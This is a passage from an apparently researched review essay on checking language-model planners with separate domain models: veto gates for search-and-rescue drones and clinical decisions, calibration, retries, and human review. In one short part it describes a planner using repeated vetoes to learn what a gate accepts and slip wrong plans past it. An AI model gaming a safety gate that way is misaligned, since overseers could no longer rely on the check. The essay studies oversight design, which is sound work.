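With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. With the separate network as a filter at the 2% level, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7% of runs. With the other two filters, it reached 39% and 32% of the reachable goals, mostly because they kept stopping it. These results come from one maze and one planner, but they support giving the checker its own view of the scene.

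A filter can also satisfy an average guarantee while doing poorly on one kind of error. The planner's summary of the image had lost information about the block, so the first filter let through 15% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. It still met the 2% limit because it caught nearly all of the more common collisions with walls. Similarly, a filter that uses a search map without rivers could meet an overall limit while missing most errors that involve a river crossing.

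Exchangeability is hard to defend for a planner, because a planner chooses its actions for a reason. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes of the ball and leave this problem to future work. For a language model planner, developers would need to calibrate on the planner's own wrong plans.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) uses conformal calibration with language model planners for robots. The calibration requires past tasks with known correct plans, and its cut-off applies to the planner's own confidence in each action. A domain-model veto would apply the cut-off to the map's score instead, since a planner can assign high confidence to a wrong action.

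Search and rescue teams can calibrate the gate more easily on right answers than on wrong plans. A team could take past searches with known find locations, score each location on a map drawn as if the search were just starting, and set the cut-off so that the gate would have blocked few of them. For a 5% limit and the 376 searches that Sava and colleagues used to test lost-person maps, the cut-off would be the 18th lowest score. On new searches of the same kind, the gate would rule out the person's true location no more than 5% of the time on average, even if the map's probabilities were badly off. The published 95% ring left out 9% of people in their sample.

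The same incident database holds more records. Tan, Kurfess and colleagues used about 12,000 of its cases to build a checker for language model agents in *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support*, but only cases with reliable coordinates would be useful here. Even with more records, this method doesn't guarantee that the gate catches anything. With a blank map, which gives every place the same score, the gate would block nothing and easily stay within the 5% limit.

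Teams should also check which error rate a guarantee covers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model both answers and is wrong from the chance that it is wrong given that it answers. Suppose a gate accepts 10 of 1,000 plans, and 5 of those 10 are wrong. Then 0.5% of all plans are both accepted and wrong, but half of the accepted plans are wrong. Mootz and colleagues limit a third rate, the share of unsafe actions that get through. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were wrong, that share would be 5% (5 of 100).

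### Blocking a plan if any plausible model predicts harm

All of these rules use a single domain model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for when nobody knows which model is right. It blocks an action if the chance of harm is too high under any plausible model among many candidates.

Suppose the mitten system had three versions of its map, each with a different walking speed through brush. "Harm" here means sending a drone somewhere the girl could not have reached.

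| Version | Posterior | Chance that the stream bank was out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.70 | 5% |
| Medium | 0.25 | 20% |
| Slow | 0.05 | 90% |

The weighted average of the last column is 13%, so a gate that averaged the versions and allowed up to 30% would accept the plan. The cautious rule instead uses the highest figure among the plausible versions. It ranks the versions by posterior and counts one as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that version and those ranked above it. With α = 0.03, the slow version stays because 0.05 is more than 3% of 1.00, so the highest figure is 90% and the gate blocks the plan. With α = 0.10, the slow version is excluded, so the highest figure is 20% and the gate accepts the plan.

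Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true model's prior, the true model stays in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the rule never underestimates the risk. If the three versions started with equal priors and the team wanted 90% confidence, α would have to be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033, so 0.03 would qualify but 0.10 wouldn't. With 1,000 equally likely versions, α would have to be below 0.0001, and the gate could keep blocking plans because of versions with very little support.

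The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. If all three maps put a river in the wrong place, the guarantee does not hold. The team would also have to calculate the posteriors accurately, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem for realistic systems.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated gambling game with ten options, where a payout above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting, with up to 25 choices per game. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it sometimes did slightly better than simple averaging and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the rule to averaging, at least in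 a game this simple.

The game also showed that risks add up when a gate checks plans one at a time. Even a rule that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per choice. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A gate that will check dozens of plans in a search needs a stricter limit for serious harms than a gate that will check one.

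*SafeCommit* (2026) combines the cautious rule with conformal calibration. The agent keeps a set of possible states of the world, calibrated on past cases to contain the true state at least, say, 95% of the time. It acts only if the action is safe in every state in the set, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most 5%. This replaces the assumption about priors with the assumption that past and new cases are exchangeable, and it requires past cases whose true state is known.

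Uncertainty makes the cautious rule stricter but makes pSAR's gate more lenient. pSAR's approach is easier to defend when a wrong flight wastes a few minutes of a drone's time. The cautious rule suits plans that could kill someone, provided that blocking them is safe.

### The Notre Dame trial

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested pSAR's gate on ten constructed scenarios and presented the work at the CAIN conference in April 2026. Three team members who had not built the planner or pSAR wrote the scenarios, two for each of five regions in Illinois, Washington, Colorado, Arkansas and California. In each region, one scenario was hypothetical and the other came from a news report of a real search, with details such as clothing invented where the report was too sparse.

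Each scenario had seven tests:

| Test | Clue |
|---|---|
| T0 | A relevant object, such as the girl's mittens |
| T1 | The same object, but blurred, partly hidden or damaged |
| T2 | An irrelevant object |
| T3 | A relevant object, with changes to the drones or the mission |
| T4 | A relevant object, with changes to the weather or surroundings |
| T5, T6 | An object far from the last known point |

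The team ran every test with elapsed times of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The planner used GPT-4, which the paper calls "GPT-4.0", at a low-randomness setting. Much stronger models now exist, and their plans could produce quite different rates.

The planner correctly classified clues as relevant or irrelevant in 57 of 60 cases. In the other three, it classified relevant clues as irrelevant. These errors came from two scenarios, one in which a bird had flown in front of the object and one in which the planner failed to identify the significance of campfire smoke. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues concluded that an outside check would add little at this stage and more at the next one, where the planner decides which areas to search.

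The gate then checked the search plans. When the map took no account of the clue, the verdicts were:

| Clue location | Accepted | Sent for review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the last known point | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Low scores mostly came from distance, short elapsed times, and barriers such as rivers and cliffs.

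When pSAR updated the map with the clue before checking the plan, approvals rose in both groups. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest that this could give the drones more autonomy, with a separate check on time and battery power to stop flights to distant clues that would use too much of either. But approvals were almost certain to rise, because the update relies on the planner's own relevance ratings.

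The paper describes a design with 350 tests but reports results for 360 (240 near and 120 remote). Neither total quite fits the gate's results, because the gate checked plans only for clues that the planner had rated relevant. Without the irrelevant objects, the design gives 200 near tests and 100 remote ones. A sixth elapsed time may explain the difference, since it would bring these to 240 and 120, but the paper lists only five.

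### Whether the verdicts were right

The scenarios don't specify where the missing person is. If a remote mitten belongs to the girl, the map has underestimated how far she went, and rejecting a search near the mitten is a false veto. If another child dropped it, the rejection is probably correct. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether the 44% rejection rate for remote clues is good or bad.

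The difference between the two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. The scenario writers placed the remote clues where they expected the map to give low probabilities, so the higher rejection rate mainly confirms that the software responds to distance. A circle around the last known point might have separated the groups just as well. A better test of the terrain model would use pairs of clues at the same distance, with one clue in each pair across a river.

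The number of tests also exaggerates the amount of evidence. The four relevant tests near the last known point are variations on one scenario, apparently with the clue in the same place. A blurred photograph or a different drone battery doesn't change the map, so for a given scenario and elapsed time, the gate often checked similar plans against nearly the same map. The results for nearby clues rest on about ten locations.

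Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues discuss several limits. They tested one safeguard on one planner, mostly in simulation, and haven't shown that it works in the field or in other domains. They used written scenarios to cover more cases, because a realistic simulated mission takes from 15 minutes to over an hour. All the clues were visible objects such as clothing, so the trial didn't cover footprints or crushed grass. They also didn't compare the safeguard with self-criticism.

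The study has no record of which plans were right and which were wrong. This is the most serious threat to its validity, but the paper doesn't list it among the threats. The paper fairly calls the trial a proof of concept, but it also concludes that the trial demonstrates that the approach can detect flawed or unsafe decisions. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing which of the blocked plans were flawed.

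## Deciding what happens when planner and model disagree

The planner wants to search the stream bank because a drone has found mittens there, but the map gives the bank only a 4% chance of containing the girl. There are three possible explanations:

- **The planner is wrong.** The mittens belong to another child.
- **The domain model is wrong.** pSAR assumes too low a walking speed through brush, or the government map omits a footbridge.
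- **The planner has information that the domain model lacks.** A neighbour has phoned to say he gave the girl a lift to the stream. The planner's prompt includes the call, but pSAR has no input for lifts.

The score is equally low in all three cases, so the gate can't distinguish them. In the earlier example, the gate blocked 70 wrong plans and 135 right ones, so the planner was wrong in 34% of disagreements. A faulty map, missing information or an overly strict threshold would have to account for the rest.

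### The broken leg

Psychologists have argued about the third explanation since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone would ignore the formula. The injury is certain and its effect is obvious, but such injuries are too rare for the formula's builders to have included them. The neighbour's phone call is like the broken leg, but a hunch that small children like water is not, because pSAR's map already accounts for the attraction of shorelines.

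Meehl wanted to know how often such exceptions justify overruling a formula. He found about 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement, and the formula did at least as well in all of them, though a few were hard to classify. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later analysed 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and human judges in 6–16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate.

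In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it. Some of these exceptions are justified, but more of them are not. The paper suggested that experts might beat the formula if they overruled it less often.

More recent evidence comes from bail hearings in a large US city, where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strict judges don't look more accurate just for releasing fewer people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

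On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 10% of the judges did better than it and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the bad judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's violent crime. A planner with information the model lacks could likewise override it well or badly.

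### How far this applies to language models

The comparison with planners is imperfect because many of the formulas in these studies came from recorded outcomes, whereas pSAR's map has no published test against real finds. The research therefore gives more support for trusting a tested domain model than an untested one.

Language models do share some weaknesses of human judges, though. Unlike a formula, people often give different answers when they get the same data. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared language models with a model trained on outcomes at predicting deaths among intensive care patients with brain haemorrhages. The language models' answers varied substantially with the prompting method, even though the patient data stayed the same.

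Letting the planner override a veto only when it is highly confident would help if its confidence were reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models overestimated which tasks they could solve and remained overconfident after repeated failures. Some models, particularly Claude models, did become much less overconfident with experience, so this weakness may not be permanent.

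A planner can also spot a broken leg and still fail to account for it. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), language models explained how a piece of context should change a forecast, then made the forecast. Even when the explanation was correct, they failed to improve the forecast in 10–30% of tasks, and this happened even with the best models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A planner might therefore mention the neighbour's phone call and still choose the wrong area. It would be safer to have the planner report the call and have a person or program add it to the map.

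*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for business forecasts, where manual adjustments can introduce bias, overreaction and undocumented changes. A language model may revise the statistical forecast only through constrained actions backed by evidence. Under such a rule, a planner could contest a veto by submitting a new fact and its source, but not by arguing that the stream still seems likely.

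Another language model acting as referee might side with the probability model too often. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models tended to favour an algorithm when choosing whether it or a human expert would make the next prediction. The more complex models in each family were better at picking the stronger predictor, but the main results come from models released by mid-2024. A referee might also soften a justified veto. When *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models betting-market probabilities, most stayed close to them but tended to give less extreme forecasts when the market probability was near 0% or 100%.

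### A case where overrides helped

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a program that rates each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault then made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

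Staff were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. The program marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those the program had marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the staff succeeded. Staff could see the original records, which were correct even when the program's inputs were wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study was retrospective, so it can't separate these causes. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

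The hotline and bail court results probably differ because people were correcting different things. Hotline staff could find facts that contradicted a faulty score. Most bail judges were overruling an algorithm whose inputs were sound, and they did it badly. Reviewers of a search plan may likewise be much better at noticing that a bridge is missing from the map than at guessing whether a 4% probability should be 15%.

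### Getting one more piece of evidence

The easiest response to a disagreement is usually a quick check, which is only worth making if its result could change the verdict. For example, the drone could photograph the label inside a mitten, or someone could ask the girl's parents to look at the picture.

Of the 205 vetoes in the example, 70 block wrong plans and 135 block right ones. A missed error is still nine times as bad as a false veto, so the threshold for blocking is again a 10% chance that the plan is wrong. If a check clears 90% of the right plans and 10% of the wrong ones, about 5% of the cleared plans are wrong, so they can go ahead. The total harm from these disagreements, measured in false vetoes, then falls from 135 to 76.5, not counting the burden of the checks themselves.

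Now suppose the check clears 20% of the wrong plans. Just over 10% of the cleared plans are then wrong, which is too many, so the gate should keep blocking even the plans that the check clears. The check is still quite accurate, but it doesn't change any of the gate's decisions.

A planner may not be the best judge of whether it needs more evidence. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models 50 synthetic medical cases, each in four versions that revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence. For each of the 200 versions, a model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. The models weren't told how much evidence remained.

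At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it. GPT 5.6 Terra handed over more cases than Gemini did, but the comparison is less fair because GPT 5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning turned off.

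Yang and Wu then looked at 105 cases in which Qwen had asked for more evidence and some was available. They compared the item it chose with one picked at random:

| After one more item | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen seemed more likely to give a diagnosis when it used the evidence it had chosen, but its diagnoses did not seem more reliable. The sample is too small to establish the increase in either total diagnoses or correct ones. In the 81 cases where the two items of evidence differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

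Giving Qwen the option to ask also had mixed results. When it could only decide or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. The cases had no agreed best action, so the study can't show how often asking was the right choice.

For a search, it may be better to use the map to decide what to check. If changing one terrain label would reverse the verdict, a drone can photograph that ground. The result should go to the domain model as well as the planner, so that the domain model can score the plan again. If only the planner receives the result, it may just become more confident.

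### Asking for a new plan

If no quick check would settle the disagreement, the planner can propose another plan. But each new attempt makes it more likely that a wrong plan will get through. If the planner proposes five wrong plans, each with an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

The table applies this to 1,000 searches. The planner is always correct on 900 of them and always wrong on the other 100. The gate still blocks 15% of correct plans, and the costs are unchanged.

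| Attempts allowed | Searches where a wrong plan passes | Searches where every right plan fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 135 | 405 |
| 2 | 51 | 20 | 479 |
| 3 | 66 | 3 | 594 |
| 5 | 83 | 0 | 749 |

A second attempt recovers most of the right plans that the gate rejected, but at these costs the extra wrong plans it lets through outweigh the benefit. With five attempts, the gate mostly just delays the planner.

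Retries would be much safer if the planner's mistakes were random. If each new plan had a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the search, about 4% of accepted plans would be wrong, whether they passed on the first attempt or the fifth. Developers can test whether the mistakes are random by checking whether plans made after a veto are wrong more often than first plans.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in practice. If a planner keeps proposing nearly the same area, it will get nearly the same score, so retries will add little risk. But if it uses each veto to learn what the gate accepts, it could pass more than 83% of the time.

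One remedy is to make the gate stricter when it allows more attempts. To keep the overall chance of passing a wrong plan at 30% over five attempts, each attempt can have only a 7% chance of passing one. The stricter gate would also block more right plans. A simpler remedy is to cap the number of attempts for each clue, so that rewording a proposal doesn't restart the count.

Repeated vetoes can also indicate a lasting fault. In the example, about 37 of the 1,000 searches would produce three vetoes in a row, and in 34 of those the planner would always be wrong. In practice, a lasting error in the map, such as a misplaced river, could cause the same pattern, so a person should review the case whether the planner or the map is at fault.

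### Telling the planner why

A planner told that the nearest bridge is two kilometres upstream may correct a real mistake, or it may abandon a good plan just because it was challenged. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with doctors' arguments instead of vetoes.

Eight language models, in 21 configurations, diagnosed 61 difficult cases from a medical journal. After choosing a diagnosis, a model received an argument for either the correct one or a plausible wrong one. A useful adviser should change its diagnosis after the first kind of argument and keep it after the second.

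| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard version | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, while the reasoning models resisted good arguments as well as bad ones. If planners responded to vetoes in the same way, one like GPT-4o would withdraw all 70 of the wrong plans in the example and about 131 of the 135 right ones, so its agreement would be almost no evidence that the veto was correct. A planner like GPT-5 with reasoning would withdraw about 19 wrong plans and 9 right ones, so its agreement would be rarer but more informative. However, an argument for a specific diagnosis is stronger than a bare rejection, and newer models may behave differently.

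Whether reasons help also depends on the model. GPT-5 (no reasoning) abandoned a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the wrong argument came without supporting reasons, and 45.7% of the time when it came with them. Adding reasons lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 73.9% to 42.9%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that models that respond like Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but examine an argument when they get one. Developers would have to test their own planner, for example by vetoing some plans known to be right and counting how many it gives up.

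Admitting uncertainty worked better in another test, where models read a doctor's notes before making their own diagnosis. With misleading notes, the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the doctor was not confident eliminated this drop and kept the benefit of good notes. A veto message could similarly include the map's uncertainty.

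Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. A search team could use the same method on revised plans, discarding any area that appears in only a few of them.

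They advise users of easily swayed models to get the model's opinion before offering their own. A gate does this on the first attempt, but once the planner has heard the objection, passing the gate is weaker evidence. Telling the planner the relevant fact about the bridge, but not the score, the threshold or the area the map rates most likely, should limit this problem. If the planner replies that a photograph shows a fallen tree across the river, the reviewer can check the photograph.

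### Falling back to a default

When nobody is free to review a plan, the drones can continue their previous search, but not indefinitely.

A team that relies on a default also needs to know how many wrong plans will pass the gate without human review. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) studied automated decisions such as whether to allow or block a message, with a cautious fallback for uncertain cases. They set a limit on the error rate among the cases that did not use the fallback. Simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the limit in about half of the settings they tested, while Learn Then Test, a method with statistical guarantees, exceeded it in 7.8%. Their tasks didn't involve planning, but the results suggest that a threshold that looks right on a small set of past cases may still let through too many errors.

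### Escalating to a person

Escalation is often the most expensive response, and the cost rises sharply as reviewers get busy. If plans arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ an hour, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts as

λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

The formula assumes that review times vary widely around their average. Suppose a review takes three minutes, so μ is 20, and the planner makes 40 plans an hour. The gate in the drone trial sent 43% of plans near the last known point to a reviewer. At that rate, about 17 plans an hour would need review, and they would wait 17 minutes on average. Halving the number of plans would cut the wait to about two minutes.

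Sorting cases by confidence can reduce the number that people need to review. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model system that recommends drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. The system combines answers from several versions of its prompt and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence. In the half of cases with the highest confidence, its recommendation matched the doctor's prescription 95% of the time, so it could leave the other half to specialists. However, matching the doctor's prescription doesn't prove that the drug was the best choice for the patient.

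A reviewer who has time to examine a disagreement may still not pay attention to it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

Many of these overrides may have been correct, but frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore the true ones. With the better planner in the earlier example, only 9% of vetoes were correct, so a reviewer who approved every vetoed plan without reading it would be right 91% of the time. No fixed number of alerts per hour is safe for every reviewer, because the share of alerts worth reading also matters.

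Reviewers can also defer too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model's answers came with sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer.

| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
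|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician adopted the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

With a supporting source, physicians accepted far more of the model's correct answers, but they became much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The sources may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say a source supported it. Still, a reviewer who sees a polished explanation beside a search plan could easily have the same trouble telling a good plan from a bad one.

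The hotline study is a better guide to what a reviewer should see. The staff had the original records and a score, with no explanation of how the program had calculated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from looking at the records. For the mitten plan, the equivalent records would be the photograph, the last known point, the time elapsed and the terrain between the girl's home and the stream. The reviewer could make a quick judgement from these before seeing the planner's argument or the map's score.

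Reviewers also need practice on ordinary plans. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine medical cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and lets their skills decay. This is an opinion piece, but De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly question whether staff who had never worked without the program would have caught its errors. A search team could have reviewers judge some plans the gate accepted, which would also reveal some errors the gate missed.

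If the reviewer finds that a neighbour did drive the girl to the stream and approves the plan, someone also has to move the last known point on the map to the stream and reset the elapsed time. Otherwise, the gate will keep blocking plans to search near the stream for the same reason.

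## What has been measured in medicine

Doctors have used statistical models of patients for decades, and many could serve as domain models. Risk scores add up points for a few findings and sort patients into categories, and researchers have tested many of them on new patients. Prediction models fitted to hospital records can use dozens of measurements at once. Bayesian diagnostic systems store how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom, then calculate the probability of each disease for a particular patient.

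A Bayesian program was diagnosing abdominal pain by 1972. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOBAYES* that early systems of this kind were accurate but didn't spread because staff had to enter every finding in a fixed format. Language models can now read ordinary notes, which removes that obstacle but adds a new source of error.

### A gate made from a risk score

The *revised Geneva score* estimates how likely it is that a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

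| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
| Surgery or leg fracture within the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75–94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing the deep veins of the leg, with swelling on one side | 4 |

On the revised Geneva score, a total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. Only 384 combinations of findings are possible, so a language model can be tested on all of them. Heston and Hwang (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*.

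Researchers first listed the findings used in a clinical risk score, without naming the score, and asked Claude how many points each deserved. Claude gave the exact published values all 20 times, including 10 times when the list was in everyday language and a different order. The researchers then described a patient with each combination of findings and asked whether the risk was low, intermediate or high. Claude's category matched the score's for an average of 41.7% of profiles when the prompt stated whether each finding was present or absent, and 62.6% when it listed only the findings that were present and added that everything else was absent.

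The first run with the present-and-absent wording came out like this:

| Category on the score | Claude: low | Claude: intermediate | Claude: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11 profiles) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate (156) | 91 | 64 | 1 |
| High (217) | 52 | 72 | 93 |

Heston and Hwang didn't build a gate, but their table shows how often one would block a classification. A gate that blocked every disagreement would stop 216 of the 384 classifications (56%), and doctors would probably soon ignore it, as they do many drug alerts. Blocking only disagreements of two risk categories would stop 52 (14%). In all 52, Claude chose low risk for a patient whose score was high.

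These rates change greatly with the wording of the prompt, even with the same patients, score and language model. In the first run with the present-only wording, the strict gate would stop 147 classifications (38%) and the lenient gate only four (1%). A hospital that changed its prompt template could therefore lose almost all its vetoes without changing the gate.

The rates also depend on the mix of patients. Heston and Hwang counted every profile once, however rare it is in practice, and more than half of the profiles are high risk. If 30% of a clinic's patients were low risk, 60% intermediate and 10% high, and the profiles within each category were equally common, then with the present-and-absent wording the strict gate would block 41% of classifications and the lenient gate 2.4%.

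None of these figures measures how often the vetoes would be right. The patients were invented, so nobody knows which of them had clots, and the score is itself only an estimate. Even so, some of Claude's answers must have been wrong. With the present-and-absent wording, 102 profiles changed category between the two runs. If each profile has one correct category, at least 102 of the 768 answers were wrong. Claude also put the patient with more risk factors in a lower category in 2–3% of the pairs where one patient had all of the other's risk factors and more.

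The most likely cause was poor calculation. Heston and Hwang asked for a one-word answer, but Claude often showed its reasoning anyway, and 91% of those answers named a Geneva score. Among the ones that also stated a total and didn't bring in a competing score, the total was correct in 89 of 97 answers when the prompt listed only the findings that were present, but in only 104 of 197 when it also listed those that were absent. Heston and Hwang suspect that listing the absent findings caused most of the problem.

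A veto is well suited to errors like these because a program that adds up points won't make them, although it would repeat any faults in the score itself. But giving the planner a calculator may be simpler. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with one on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six other clinical calculators. The model could also question a simulated doctor, and it reached the correct category in 99.6% of cases. A veto that only repeated the calculation would have had almost no errors to catch.

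### When the notes leave out a finding

Heston and Hwang's profiles were complete, but doctors' notes often aren't. Vera Zúñiga used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract findings from 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's category. For HEART, a score for chest pain, the figure was 13%.

In the synthetic cases, treating anything the notes don't mention as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. A gate that handled missing information this way could approve a "low risk" classification it should have flagged, or veto a correct "high risk" one.

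Vera Zúñiga's alternative is to calculate every total the missing findings allow. Suppose a patient's known findings add up to 9 on the Geneva score, and the notes don't record whether the patient has had a clot before. The total is then either 9 or 12, so the risk is either intermediate or high. A gate could safely block "low", but it would need the patient's clot history before blocking "intermediate" or "high".

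This need not require many more questions. In the synthetic cases, a program that asked only about findings that could change the category asked 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 for one that asked about every missing finding, and both were right 99.4% of the time. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave a wrong answer or none, the accuracy of both programs fell to 87.0%, mostly because they could no longer settle on a category.

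### A language model that revises a statistical model

In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual roles by having a statistical model propose the treatment and a language model check it.

The study covered 1,261 intensive care stays in San Diego by patients at high risk of needing a ventilator. Doctors had first given each patient either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, which usually pushes air in through a mask. RepFlow-CFR, a neural network fitted to hospital records, estimated the risk of needing a ventilator under each treatment and recommended the one with the lower risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared this recommendation with clinical guidelines and the patient's notes before making its own recommendation.

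| Recommendation | RepFlow-CFR | After Claude's review |
|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive ventilation | 891 | 759 |
| High-flow oxygen | 252 | 205 |
| Either | 118 | 297 |

Claude must have changed at least 179 recommendations (14%), and possibly many more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. This figure measures only how often the checker intervened.

Three critical care physicians reviewed Claude's recommendations in 20 cases. The recommendations fitted the guidelines in 19 cases, but the physicians agreed with them in only 13. They found errors or important omissions in 11 cases and judged that two of these could have caused severe harm or death. Some recommendations overlooked reasons to avoid a mask, such as vomiting blood. The prompt had not emphasised such reasons, partly because staff often have to check for them at the bedside. Lu and colleagues chose the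 cases to be varied and challenging, so 13 out of 20 is not an estimate of the agreement rate across all 1,261.

Claude's opinion also wasn't independent. Its prompt included RepFlow-CFR's recommendation and the 50 measurements that had most influenced that recommendation, so Claude could adopt the recommendation along with any mistake in it. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers could have run the same cases without RepFlow-CFR's output and counted how many of Claude's answers changed.

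The prompt also contained doctors' notes from the previous 72 hours, some of which may have mentioned the planned treatment. This could help explain why Claude's recommendations matched actual care more often. Of the patients for whom Claude recommended high-flow oxygen, 92% received it, compared with 68% of those for whom RepFlow-CFR recommended it.

Patients generally did better when their treatment matched Claude's recommendation. The most striking difference was among the 205 patients for whom Claude recommended high-flow oxygen:

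| Treatment received | Later needed a ventilator |
|---|---|
| High-flow oxygen, as recommended | 46 of 188 (24%) |
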